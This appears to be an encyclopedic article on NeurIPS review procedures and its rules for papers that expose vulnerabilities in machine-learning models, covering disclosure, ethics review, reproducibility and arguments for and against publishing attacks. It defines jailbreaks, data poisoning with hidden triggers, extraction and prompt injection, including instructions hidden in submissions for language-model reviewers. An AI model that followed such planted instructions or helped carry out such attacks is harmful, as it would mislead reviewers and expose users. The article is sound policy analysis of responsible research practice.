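# NeurIPS and the publication of research on attacks against machine-learning models

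## How NeurIPS selects papers, and what counts as an attack on a model

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is an annual scientific meeting on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. According to *NeurIPS 2026*, a report by Sokolov and Kogan (2026) for the cloud-computing company Nebius, about 600 scientists attended the first meeting, in Denver in 1987, and its proceedings held 90 papers. Two other conferences have comparable standing: ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The three cover much the same subjects and share many authors and reviewers. A good deal of the research on attacking machine-learning models appears at one of them. The rest goes mostly to conferences on computer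 security or language processing, which have their own review procedures.

Most sciences treat a conference talk as a preview of a journal article, but computer scientists usually treat the conference paper as the main publication. Their leading conferences review full papers, reject the majority, and publish the rest in permanent proceedings. Speed is a major reason, since conferences set fixed dates for submissions and decisions, while a journal can take a year or more over successive rounds of revision. Hiring committees in machine learning therefore judge candidates' conference papers much as biology departments judge journal articles. One or two acceptances at NeurIPS can determine which employers offer a doctoral student an interview.

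Acceptance also puts the author in front of a large audience. According to its 2025 fact sheet, NeurIPS had 1,354 attendees in 2010 and about 26,400 registrations in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025).

### The growth of the main track

The main track is the conference's general programme of research papers, and it has grown almost as fast as the audience. Silva (2026) counted the papers accepted at the large machine-learning conferences for *Whose Safety?*, a study of which harms safety researchers address. The table shows those counts alongside the number of submissions to NeurIPS. The submission figures for 2020 and 2025 come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and those for the years between come from a community tally, Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*.

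| Year | Submissions to NeurIPS | Accepted at NeurIPS | Share accepted | Accepted at ICML | Accepted at ICLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,898 | 20.0% | 1,084 | 687 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 25.6% | 1,183 | 859 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 25.7% | 1,233 | 1,094 |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | 26.1% | 1,828 | 1,573 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,034 | 25.7% | 2,610 | 2,260 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,286 | 24.5% | 3,330 | 3,703 |

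(The conference's own total for 2025 is 5,290, four more than Silva's.) The share of submissions that NeurIPS accepts has barely changed since 2021, so nearly all the growth since then comes from people submitting more papers. For 2026, Sokolov and Kogan count 7,896 main-track papers at NeurIPS, about 50% more than the year before, compared with 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. Their figures are a company's count, based on data from OpenReview, the website the conferences use for reviewing. With this much growth, the number of papers on attacks could rise even if the field were no more interested in attacks, so their share of all papers is a better guide to that interest.

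### One submission, from preprint to poster

Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to make a commercial language model reveal private passages from its training data. The student can publish at once by posting a preprint, a paper put online before or without peer review, usually on the public repository arXiv. NeurIPS (2026) allows this in its handbook for main-track authors and reviewers, even if the preprint names its authors. The organisers ask that the preprint not mention a submission to NeurIPS, and they warn that aggressively advertising a paper under review may break the anonymity rules. They also treat preprints and published papers alike when judging what was already known. Work that appeared online after 1 March 2026 generally counts as simultaneous, and reviewers may not reject a submission for resembling it. The student can therefore use a dated preprint to establish who found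 the flaw first, without needing an acceptance.

A submission is a PDF with up to nine pages of content, followed by references, any appendices, and a checklist covering topics such as reproducibility and societal impact. The authors enter their names in a form that reviewers cannot see and leave them out of the paper and any attached code. They also choose one of five types of contribution (general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results), and reviewers adjust their criteria to the type. Everyone who handles the submission must keep it confidential, so sending a paper to NeurIPS does not in itself release the finding. During the review, the authors may not send the same work to another archival venue, such as a security conference, unless they first withdraw it from NeurIPS.

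Reviewers then bid by marking the submissions they would like to review, and the organisers use the bids as one input when assigning papers. They exclude anyone who shares a recent employer with an author, has written a research article with one in the past three years, or has a close personal tie to one. An author can abuse bidding by arranging for a friend to bid on a paper and then praise it. The program chairs run a given year's review and make the final decisions. In NeurIPS's account of the 2025 review, they said they had relied less on bids because of this risk, and more on OpenReview's matching software. They thought the change had probably introduced errors of a different kind.

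In 2026 the main reviewing period ran from 29 May to 25 June, according to the reviewing guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track, which follows the main track's calendar (NeurIPS, 2026). Each reviewer rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives it an overall score from 1 to 6, where 3 means a borderline rejection and 4 a borderline acceptance. Reviewers also score their own confidence. A reviewer who suspects a serious ethical problem can raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to a second group of reviewers for comment. These ethics reviewers only advise, but the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

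An area chair, a researcher who oversees reviewing for a group of papers, then reads the reviews and writes a first assessment of what the authors would have to resolve. On 22 July the student sees the reviews and the assessment and has five days to reply. The student can write up to 10,000 characters in reply to each review and can report new results, but cannot upload a revised paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper for a week. The discussion continues for another week, but the authors can no longer see it. The area chair then writes a recommendation and goes through it with a senior area chair, who supervises about ten area chairs and takes the harder cases to the program chairs.

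Reviewers' scores do not decide on their own which papers NeurIPS accepts. The program chairs said that in 2025 many area chairs fought for papers their reviewers disliked, and that the program chairs often followed the area chair's lead. Some papers with high scores were rejected because an area chair found a serious fault too late for the authors to respond. The program chairs added that some reviewers had raised their scores only to end an argument with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private. They also said that space at the venue had almost no effect on decisions, since they accepted comfortably fewer papers than it could hold.

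NeurIPS released its 2026 decisions on 24 September, almost four months after reviewing began. If a paper is accepted, OpenReview publishes its reviews, the area chair's assessment and the discussion with the authors, without naming the reviewers. The authors get a tenth page, revise the paper in response to the comments, and add a statement of their funding and competing interests. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) also asked them for a summary of at most 150 words for readers outside the field, including journalists and policymakers. If a paper is rejected, it and its reviews stay private unless the authors choose to make them public within two weeks, in which case OpenReview marks the paper as rejected. The authors can still post a preprint or submit the paper elsewhere.

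The last step is to present the paper in December 2026, at the main site in Sydney or at one of the two satellites in Atlanta and Paris. At least one author must register for the conference, and the organisers can withdraw the paper's accepted status if nobody presents it in person. Nearly everyone presents a poster. NeurIPS counted 5,290 posters and 87 talks in the 2025 programme.

### The other programmes

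A paper "at NeurIPS" may not have gone through the main track. The conference runs several programmes, and their acceptance standards differ enough to matter when someone cites a finding as a NeurIPS result.

The evaluations and datasets track, which was still called datasets and benchmarks in 2025, takes papers on how to test models and on the data for doing so. Under NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers use the same four criteria as in the main track but interpret them differently. A new dataset is not enough on its own; the paper must also explain which claims about models others can check with it. A paper does not need a new method, since exposing a failure in existing methods counts as original work. A collection of prompts for testing whether models resist manipulation would fit this track. If the main contribution is a reusable tool, authors must submit working code with the paper, which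 the main track only encourages.

The NeurIPS position paper track is for papers that argue for a view about what the field should do. It received 969 submissions in 2026, and the organisers ran them through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. NeurIPS (2026) reported on its blog that 273 got the maximum score, meaning that Pangram found AI-generated text in every section of the paper it examined. Sokolov and Kogan report that the organisers rejected 178 submissions without review after the check.

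In the competition programme, the organisers select the contests, and contestants can enter without first having a paper accepted. The 2025 meeting had 19 contests. Subjects for 2026 include physics, healthcare, robotics and the evaluation of AI systems, according to the July newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026).

Workshops are one-day meetings on a narrower theme, and the NeurIPS label is most likely to mislead when it is attached to a workshop paper. NeurIPS (2026) announced in August that it had chosen 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, an acceptance rate close to the main track's. But that rate applies to organisers' proposals, which are judged on their theme, speakers and logistics. Each chosen workshop that wants papers then issues its own call, and its organisers can set whatever standard they like for accepting them. Many workshops are also non-archival, so authors can present early work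 there and submit the full version to the main track afterwards.

NeurIPS also has a journal track, which in 2026 includes 88 papers that had already passed review at one of three journals, 64 of them at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

### Attacks, defences and disclosure

In machine learning, an attack is a method that makes a model misbehave, or extracts private data or the model's parameters, against its owner's wishes. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behavior. An ordinary mistake by a model doesn't count as an attack, even if it is harmful, because nobody set out to cause it.

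Researchers classify attacks by which part of the system the attacker acts on. In the oldest large family of attacks at machine-learning conferences, the attacker slightly alters a picture or text so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. In poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns a fault, which may stay hidden until a chosen signal appears. In extraction, the attacker queries a finished model to recover private data from its training or to reconstruct its parameters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

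Prompt injection is an attack closely related to the jailbreak, in which someone hides instructions in a document so that a language model reading it will follow them. NeurIPS has to guard against this in its own reviewing. In a 2026 experiment, the organisers let some reviewers use a language model that NeurIPS supplied, and the conference handbook forbids authors to hide such instructions in their papers.

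A defence is a method meant to make an attack fail, such as training a model on adversarial examples or filtering requests before they reach the model. Many papers contain both an attack and a defence, either because the authors break an earlier defence before proposing their own or because they propose a remedy for the attack they describe.

Most of this work is dual use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm, whatever its authors intended. A program that searches automatically for jailbreaks helps a company test its model before release, but it works just as well for someone who wants answers the model is meant to refuse.

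Computer security researchers usually handle this problem through coordinated disclosure. The researcher first tells the owner of the flawed system, the two agree on a period for repair, and the researcher publishes when it ends. NeurIPS calls this responsible disclosure, and its Code of Ethics asks authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the owner's disclosure procedure. It works best when one company runs the system and can change it for everyone. It works less well when the weakness affects a whole class of models, or when thousands of people have already downloaded a model's parameters and nobody can recall the copies.

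Disclosure periods are also set independently of the peer-review schedule. In software security, researchers commonly wait ninety days between warning a company and publishing. If the student with the data leak had warned the company on 29 May 2026, the day reviewing opened, that period would have ended on 27 August, four weeks before NeurIPS announced its decisions.

### Where acceptance could make a difference

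By the time NeurIPS decides whether to accept a paper, the researcher has done the work, may have warned the model's owner, and has often put the paper online. The prospect of acceptance, or the decision itself, could still change what happens at several points.

The review process could influence what researchers choose to study. A student who needs accepted papers has reason to pick topics that reviewers reward, so if reviewers favoured attacks over defences, more students would look for attacks. This influence would be the deepest and the hardest to detect, because it would occur before any paper was submitted.

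The prospect of acceptance could also change what researchers write. Reviewers can demand a stronger experiment, a discussion of misuse or a proposed remedy, and authors who want their paper accepted have a strong reason to comply. Anyone can look for such changes by comparing a preprint posted before the review with the final version.

NeurIPS may also affect when authors release their findings. They may hurry a finding out to meet a deadline, before the owner has repaired the system, or hold it back until the decision comes. Under its preprint rule, NeurIPS forces neither, so any effect on timing must come from the authors' own habits and worries.

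Acceptance may instead affect only which researchers get noticed. Sokolov and Kogan point out that nobody reads all 7,896 papers, and they recommend 20, each of which receives a prize of computing time from their company. If acceptance brings only attention, the same attacks would become public on the same dates without the conference, and a stricter rule at NeurIPS would affect careers far more than it would affect what attackers can learn.

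## What the conference's rules require of papers that expose vulnerabilities

Before 2020, NeurIPS did not require authors to discuss how others might misuse their work. It now has a code of ethics, a checklist and ethics flags on the review form, all of which apply to papers that present a new attack. These documents are much better evidence of what the organisers ask for than of what authors do.

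### From an impact statement to a code

In early 2020 the organisers announced that every submission had to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering both harmful and beneficial consequences for society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared this requirement with older kinds of oversight. University review boards approve research on human subjects before it begins, and some funding agencies ask about a project's impact before they pay for it. NeurIPS asked only at submission, when the research was finished, but its requirement applied to nearly all papers and included what other people might later do with a result. This much wider scope matters for research on attacks, because many attacks involve no human subjects and so would not come under a university board's review.

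Reviewers could not reject a paper solely for its impact statement. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), they marked whether the statement was adequate and whether the submission raised ethical concerns, but their overall score had to be independent of their answer about ethics. A submission could raise concerns if, for instance, its methods had "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Few researchers who wrote attack papers would have described their work that way, since they usually present an attack as a way to find a weakness so that someone can repair it.

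In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) introduced a public list of what counts as an ethical problem and acknowledged that authors in 2020 had not had one. They drafted it as a committee of machine-learning researchers, AI ethics specialists and legal scholars. The program chairs also added a checklist for authors, with some wording from an earlier checklist on reproducibility (NeurIPS, 2021). Authors have therefore answered questions about repeating their experiments and about misuse of their results on the same form since the checklist was introduced.

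Under the early guidelines, if a new adversarial attack might give malicious people too much power, the organisers expected authors to offer defences or other remedies, "as is standard in computer security". The sentence was still in NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*.

In the first year of the guidelines, submissions regularly described attacks on publicly deployed systems without the responsible organisation having been adequately informed before publication, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* by Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021). The Code of Ethics has a clause on this problem. NeurIPS adopted the Code in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), and reprinted it in the 2026 handbook with stronger penalties.

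### The clauses that bear on attacks

Besides the clause on following the owner's disclosure procedure, several other clauses in the NeurIPS Code affect attack papers. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct before they get access. If an application of the research could open security holes in the real world, the researchers should take concrete steps to recommend or build protection against them. Every submission should include enough information for others to reproduce its results.

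NeurIPS uses "should" in all of these clauses, but it uses firmer language for a few things it refuses outright, including research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, that would exclude many attack papers, since a working jailbreak can help someone commit fraud. NeurIPS almost certainly doesn't intend this, because attacks are an ordinary kind of contribution in its checklist, but the Code contains no test for distinguishing permitted attacks from prohibited ones.

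Authors must state in the checklist whether they complied. NeurIPS (2026) sets 16 questions in its formatting instructions for submissions, and authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and a justification of one or two sentences. The organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, and they publish the answers with accepted papers. Authors must state whether their research conforms to the Code "in every respect", whether they discuss possible harms, and whether they describe safeguards for risky data and models. A "no" is generally not a reason for rejection, but authors who depart from the Code must explain the special circumstances.

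None of the 16 questions covers whether authors warned the owner of the system they attacked. Authors have to remember the disclosure clause when they answer the general question about the Code. The safeguards question also fits attacks poorly. It plainly applies to a collection of successful jailbreaks, which is a dataset, but a program that searches for new jailbreaks is neither data nor a model.

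The expectation that authors supply a defence has weakened. In its checklist, NeurIPS (2022) told authors who identified harms that they "should" discuss remedies, such as "providing defenses in addition to attacks". The 2026 version keeps the example but changes "should" to "could". Since the Code accepts a recommendation in place of a finished defence, a team that has only an attack can comply by suggesting some way to protect the system.

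### Reproducing an attack

For papers on attacks, the NeurIPS reproducibility clause conflicts with the clauses on safe release, because readers must be able to carry out an attack to reproduce it. NeurIPS does not say which takes priority.

The checklist favours reproducibility, one of the few subjects on which NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will view a "no" answer unfavourably. Authors may withhold their code, and reviewers cannot reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to the contribution. But if the contribution is a new algorithm, the paper should make clear how to reproduce it. If a paper describes a jailbreak method in that much detail, withholding the code delays a competent attacker only by the time it takes to rewrite it.

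NeurIPS allows authors to restrict access to a model, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. This works well for a dangerous model that the authors can keep on their own servers, but less well for an attack, because the dangerous part is usually an idea described in the paper itself.

Handling disclosure well can also leave a paper with a result that nobody else can check. If the company running a model fixes the flaw after being warned, readers can no longer repeat the attack on the live system. They have to trust the paper's figures unless the company keeps the old version available.

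Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a way of reconciling the two demands. They are concerned with papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough to release. Such claims often rest on tests that outsiders cannot repeat, for instance because a company reports that its model refused 99% of jailbreaks but keeps the jailbreaks secret. The proposal has three levels of disclosure:

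- Public disclosure is the default. Authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and can then make ordinary empirical claims.
- Controlled disclosure is for material that would create a real risk if it were public. A confidential panel or approved auditors examine it, while the public gets a summary and a justification for what is missing.
- Restricted disclosure is for material too dangerous even for confidential review. Authors may still mention the result as background, but cannot use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

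Authors would also list their safety claims and state any uncertainty caused by later changes to the model. This would at least make the problem of repaired systems visible. The panel could make material under controlled disclosure public if it found the secrecy unnecessary.

The controlled level would suit attack papers, because a panel could confirm that an attack works before the method becomes public. But the proposal as written would miss many of them. It applies to papers that argue for a conclusion about deployment, danger thresholds or the adequacy of safeguards, or that test for certain dangerous abilities, such as conducting cyberattacks without human help. A paper that only reports a new way to jailbreak a commercial chatbot could fall outside it. NeurIPS would also have to find qualified people to inspect the material, on top of its ordinary reviewing.

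### What the disclosure clause leaves open

NeurIPS does not set a waiting period. It refers authors to the procedures of the vulnerable system's owner, so they have a clear answer only if the owner has reasonable procedures. A company could demand that authors not disclose a vulnerability until it has fixed it, however long that takes, and the Code contains no exception for this or for a company that never replies.

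Practice in computer security gives the owner of a flawed system less control. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the researcher's warning as a best-effort report, which gives the owner a chance to fix the flaw but no veto over the paper. NeurIPS uses the older term, "responsible disclosure". *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) notes that this term assumes one side's view of what behaviour is responsible.

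The clause is hardest to apply to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot repair other people's copies, and warning everyone who runs the model would amount to publishing the flaw. Security researchers have faced a similar problem with products whose makers no longer exist. Lent and colleagues mention reporting such flaws to a computer emergency response team, an organisation that coordinates responses to them, or to a small trusted community, but NeurIPS mentions neither option.

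NeurIPS also does not say whether posting a preprint counts as publication for disclosure purposes. Lent and colleagues treat posting on arXiv as public disclosure, which seems right, since an attacker can read a paper there as easily as in the proceedings. The NeurIPS preprint rules cover anonymity and priority, so an author could follow them and still reveal a flaw before the owner has repaired it.

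Checking compliance is difficult too. Reviewers do not know who the authors are, and correspondence with a company would normally identify them. A reviewer cannot ask the company either, because that would reveal a confidential submission, so in practice the reviewer has to trust what the authors say.

### Who can stop a paper

Reviewers who raise an ethics flag choose a category of concern on the form, such as "Safety and security". Ethics reviewers then judge whether the concern is valid and whether the authors have done enough to address it. The 2024 NeurIPS guidelines do not require a paper to remove the risk completely.

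In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that only the main review decides whether a paper is accepted and that ethics review is not disciplinary. Bengio, Raji and colleagues likewise called the 2021 ethics reviews "educational, not prohibitive". In extreme cases, the program chairs alone can now reject a paper on ethical grounds. They also made that decision in 2021, but the 2023 NeurIPS guidelines assigned it to the area chairs.

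Ethical concerns can also lead to rejection through a less formal route. In 2020, NeurIPS told reviewers to keep their scores separate from ethical concerns. It has since dropped that instruction, and its descriptions of the two lowest overall scores now mention ethical considerations that the authors have not properly addressed. Reviewers who see a clear problem can take it to the area chair without an ethics review, and one of the handbook's examples is a paper that fails to discuss the dual use of its method. The area chair can then ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to try another conference. For a typical attack paper, this discretion probably matters more than the program chairs' power, since leaving out a paragraph on misuse is much more common than an extreme violation.

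NeurIPS does not publicly label papers flagged for ethics review, and the ethics reviews of accepted papers become public only if the authors choose. If a paper exposes a vulnerability in a company's product, the company may be unable to tell whether anyone at the conference asked about disclosure.

### Investigation after publication

In 2025 NeurIPS claimed the right to investigate at any time whether authors had followed its Code of Conduct, which covers professional behaviour and research integrity. The 2026 handbook extends this right to the Code of Ethics, including after the conference. Penalties can include revoking the paper's publication status, informing the authors' employers and other conferences, and imposing sanctions at future meetings. A copy of the Code of Ethics on the conference website lacks this clause and includes only the right to refuse a presentation.

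The new power to investigate suits attack papers, because a company may learn only from reading the paper that nobody warned it about the vulnerability. The Code gives a hotline address for reports and does not limit who may use it, so the company could presumably complain. The organisers would then have to decide whether ignoring a clause that says "should" is a violation. Authors suspected of plagiarism or collusion have a stated right to respond before the program chairs decide, but the handbook gives no such right in these investigations.

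Revoking a paper's status also doesn't withdraw the attack, which by then will have been copied across the internet. The penalty affects the authors' careers, so it can protect users only by deterring authors before they publish.

### The rules at ICML, TMLR and ACL Rolling Review

ICML bases the guidelines on its *Research Ethics* page on the NeurIPS Code but requires less of authors. They must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly connected to their work, and ICML strongly encourages them to propose remedies where feasible. They need not comprehensively address speculative misuse of a general method. The example under privacy and security concerns personal data, and the page does not mention warning the owner of a vulnerable system. Because the page refers readers to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller discussion, it is unclear whether the Code's disclosure clause applies to ICML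 authors.

The ethics guidelines of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) kept the older NeurIPS sentence that expects defences to accompany a dangerous new attack. They have no clause on disclosing vulnerabilities to the owners of affected systems. This difference affects NeurIPS because TMLR papers can be presented at the conference through its journal track.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language processing, suggests in its checklist that authors "consider citing" earlier work on remedies, again with defences alongside attacks as an example. Reviewers must justify each ethics flag in writing, but Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complained that a large majority of flags came without a justification, and warned that too many flags could hold up valuable research. They added that a dataset does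 not need a full ethics review merely because it could have a dual use.

Of these four venues, NeurIPS thus has the most explicit rule about warning owners, while TMLR has the firmest wording about supplying a defence.

### A flaw found in April 2026

Suppose a team finds a flaw in a deployed commercial model in early April 2026. It warns the vendor, the company that runs the model, on 15 April, and they agree on a 90-day disclosure period. The table combines that period with the dates NeurIPS (2026) set for the main track and ethics review. The start date for reviewing comes from the guidelines of the NeurIPS (2026) evaluations and datasets track.

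| Date in 2026 | Days since the warning | Event | Who can now learn of the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 April | 0 | The team warns the vendor | The vendor |
| 6 May | 21 | The team submits the full paper | Nobody new |
| 29 May | 44 | Reviewing begins | The reviewers and area chair |
| 6 July | 82 | Ethics review begins, if a reviewer has flagged the paper | The ethics reviewers |
| 14 July | 90 | The disclosure period ends | Anyone, if the team posts a preprint |
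| 22 July | 98 | The team sees its reviews | Nobody new |
| 24 September | 162 | NeurIPS announces its decisions | Anyone, once NeurIPS publishes the accepted paper |
| 8 December | 237 | The main conference opens in Sydney | The conference audience |

The vendor learns of the flaw more than six weeks before the reviewers do, but several reviewers then know about it for the second half of the disclosure period, when the vendor may still be repairing it. The conference relies on them to keep it confidential and forbids them to show a submission to any language model that NeurIPS has not approved. A reviewer who pasted the paper into a commercial chatbot could reveal the flaw to the company that runs it.

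If the team posts no preprint, the public learns of the attack from NeurIPS at least 72 days after the vendor's deadline. If it posts one on 14 July, the agreed day, the attack becomes public during the ethics review. The ethics reviewers could still recommend changes to the paper, but they could no longer keep the method from attackers.

A preprint posted on 6 May, the day of the deadline, would reveal the flaw 69 days too early. NeurIPS's preprint rules allow this, and only the disclosure clause counts against it. If the team waited and a rival posted a preprint in June, NeurIPS would count the rival's paper as simultaneous work, so the team would lose only its public claim to have been first.

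The conference calendar leaves plenty of time for disclosure. A team could warn the vendor as late as 26 June, the day after the main reviewing period ends, and still give it 90 days before the decisions. But if the team has warned nobody and an ethics reviewer notices, the team would see the reviewer's advice on 22 July at the earliest. If it warned the vendor that day, the 90 days would end on 20 October, almost four weeks after the decisions. The program chairs could make acceptance conditional on changes, as they did with a few papers in 2021, but the handbook has no procedure for accepting a paper and keeping it secret until the vendor is ready.

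### A reviewer who works for the vendor

Suppose the team has not warned the vendor, and one of the paper's reviewers works for that vendor. The NeurIPS conflict rules would not necessarily prevent the assignment, since they concern a reviewer's ties to the authors, not to the company whose product the team attacked. The reviewer could learn of the flaw on 29 May, 118 days before the decisions, while the colleagues responsible for the model remain unaware of it.

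Kohno and colleagues analyse almost the same case. In their version, the flaw is very serious and will take a long time to repair, and the reviewer has promised confidentiality with the employer's approval. They based the case on real situations in security research, although they knew of no public account of one. To bring out the disagreement, they let the reviewer choose only between telling the company and staying silent.

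Someone who judges actions by their consequences would tell the company, because silence could expose millions of users to serious harm, even though the authors might lose control of their timing and perhaps a publication. Someone who puts duties first would stay silent, because the reviewer made a promise to the authors and the conference. Kohno and colleagues add the Kantian argument that if every reviewer broke confidentiality when there seemed to be a good reason, authors could not trust anyone with their submissions, and peer review would become impossible.

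NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential, so a reviewer may not warn their employer about a flaw that a submission exposes in the employer's model. Reviewers also may not use a submission's results in their own work until the results are public and they have the author's permission, so the reviewer cannot quietly fix the flaw either. In 2020, NeurIPS let reviewers discuss a submission with others if the program chairs approved, but the 2026 confidentiality rule contains no such exception.

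The employee can still go to the program chairs, who already have access to the paper. The chairs could ask the authors to warn the vendor at once, but Kohno and colleagues argue that authors who want their paper accepted might not feel free to refuse. They also suggest that it may be unfair for one company to get an early warning merely because one of its employees is a reviewer.

The NeurIPS chairs can reasonably answer both objections. The Code already says that authors should follow the owner's disclosure procedure, so the chairs would be reminding them of an existing rule. That rule protects every vendor, whether or not it employs a reviewer. The chairs can also ask the authors about disclosure without revealing who raised the issue. If the authors refuse to follow the procedure, the chairs can reject the paper, but the handbook does not authorise them to warn the vendor.

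Authors can avoid most of this by contacting the vendor before they submit and saying so in the paper. The employee would then know that the company has already been warned, without asking colleagues about a confidential submission.

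## The arguments for and against publishing attacks, and what researchers think of them

NeurIPS asks authors to follow the owner's disclosure procedure. This practice comes from a compromise that security researchers and software companies reached after a long dispute. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point to the CERT Coordination Center, which has arranged fixes and publication dates with software companies since 1988.

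The compromise makes sense if publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers in the end. The reasons to believe this are good for ordinary software but weaker for some flaws in machine-learning models.

### The case for openness

Advocates of openness assume that attackers will find a flaw whether or not anyone publishes it, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed. Defenders also need the details, because a programmer can do little with a vague warning. A company that relies on secrecy may also believe its product is safe when it has only been lucky.

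*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's explanation of why these arguments suit software better than warfare. Flaws in widely used software are hard to hide, and programmers who learn of one can improve the code. An army that published the location of its land mines would help the enemy and learn little from outsiders.

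AI researchers made the same arguments in 2019, after OpenAI delayed releasing the parameters of the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. The company feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news, and called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own model, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy would not work. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI had waited several months.

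People worried that someone would use GPT-2 or Grover, which were working models, to deceive others. A jailbreak paper instead describes an attack on a model. It is more like a report of a software flaw, because it exposes a fault that the model's developer may be able to repair.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe, both then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, compare what attackers and defenders can do after a publication with what they could have done without it. They call the knowledge that someone would have acquired anyway "counterfactual possession". Publication adds less to the danger if attackers would have discovered a flaw themselves or learned about it from one another.

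Researchers also often defend publishing an attack by saying that a rival group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every group could use it to excuse itself. They think researchers should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is sensible advice for a conference writing its rules, but a single team still has to decide what to do when it cannot stop its rivals from publishing.

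Attackers must also be able to use published research. This depends on whether they read it, how much more work and money an attack would take, and how easily they can use defensive knowledge for attacks. For example, someone who knows how a detector works may be able to evade it.

Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that 80% of expert criminals could use a published jailbreak, but 70% would have found an equivalent one anyway. Publication gives only 10% of them an ability they would otherwise lack. If 40% of less expert criminals could use it and only 2% would have found one, the figure is 38%.

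The zone also depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea mostly helps experts who could almost have reached it on their own, while finished code helps people who could not have written it. Trained parameters are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe again consider what people already know and can use, and then add three further factors:

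- **Resources for finding a solution.** A publication does more good if it prompts many additional people to work on the problem.
- **Whether an effective solution exists.** A superficial fault is easier to remove than one built into the fundamentals of a system. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks would overwhelm any defence.
- **The cost of spreading the solution.** The owner of a website can change it for everyone at once, while other repairs require thousands of people to act separately.

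The greater the potential harm, the more a publication can help or hurt security, so publishing a flaw in Facebook matters more than publishing the same flaw in a small website. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, which could make a publication worthwhile overall even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

Software does well by these criteria because companies can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Locks are harder to repair. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple, complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks by hand. Publishing such a flaw was normal in computer security, but locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

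Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to resemble the locks. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, a habit that no company can patch. Detection may not be a solution either. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles its detector could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Screening telephone calls for artificial voices might also require widespread surveillance.

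Large technology companies would often have to build the defences, but they are also among those most likely to discover the relevant ideas themselves, so they may learn little from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than with computer security research.

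Their main reason, the difficulty of changing social habits, applies only weakly to attacks on models. A company that runs a chatbot can change it centrally, as it can a website. The depth of the flaw and the number of people who must act to repair it matter more for these attacks.

### Three flaws compared

The table applies the framework to three hypothetical flaws. The first is a programming mistake in the filter that screens requests to a company's chatbot. The second is a vulnerability to jailbreaks that results from how developers train language models. The third is a weakness in a model whose parameters anyone can download.

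| | Mistake in a chatbot's filter | Weakness caused by training | Weakness in released parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Perhaps, by trying many requests | Often, if known methods expose it | Often, because they can study their own copies |
| Can anyone repair it? | Yes, within a day | Only partly | In the next version, but not in every existing copy |
| Who has to act? | One company | Every developer with the same problem | Everyone who runs a copy |
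| What does a delay achieve? | Time for a full repair | Time to block the known jailbreaks | Time to warn some users and prepare a safer version |

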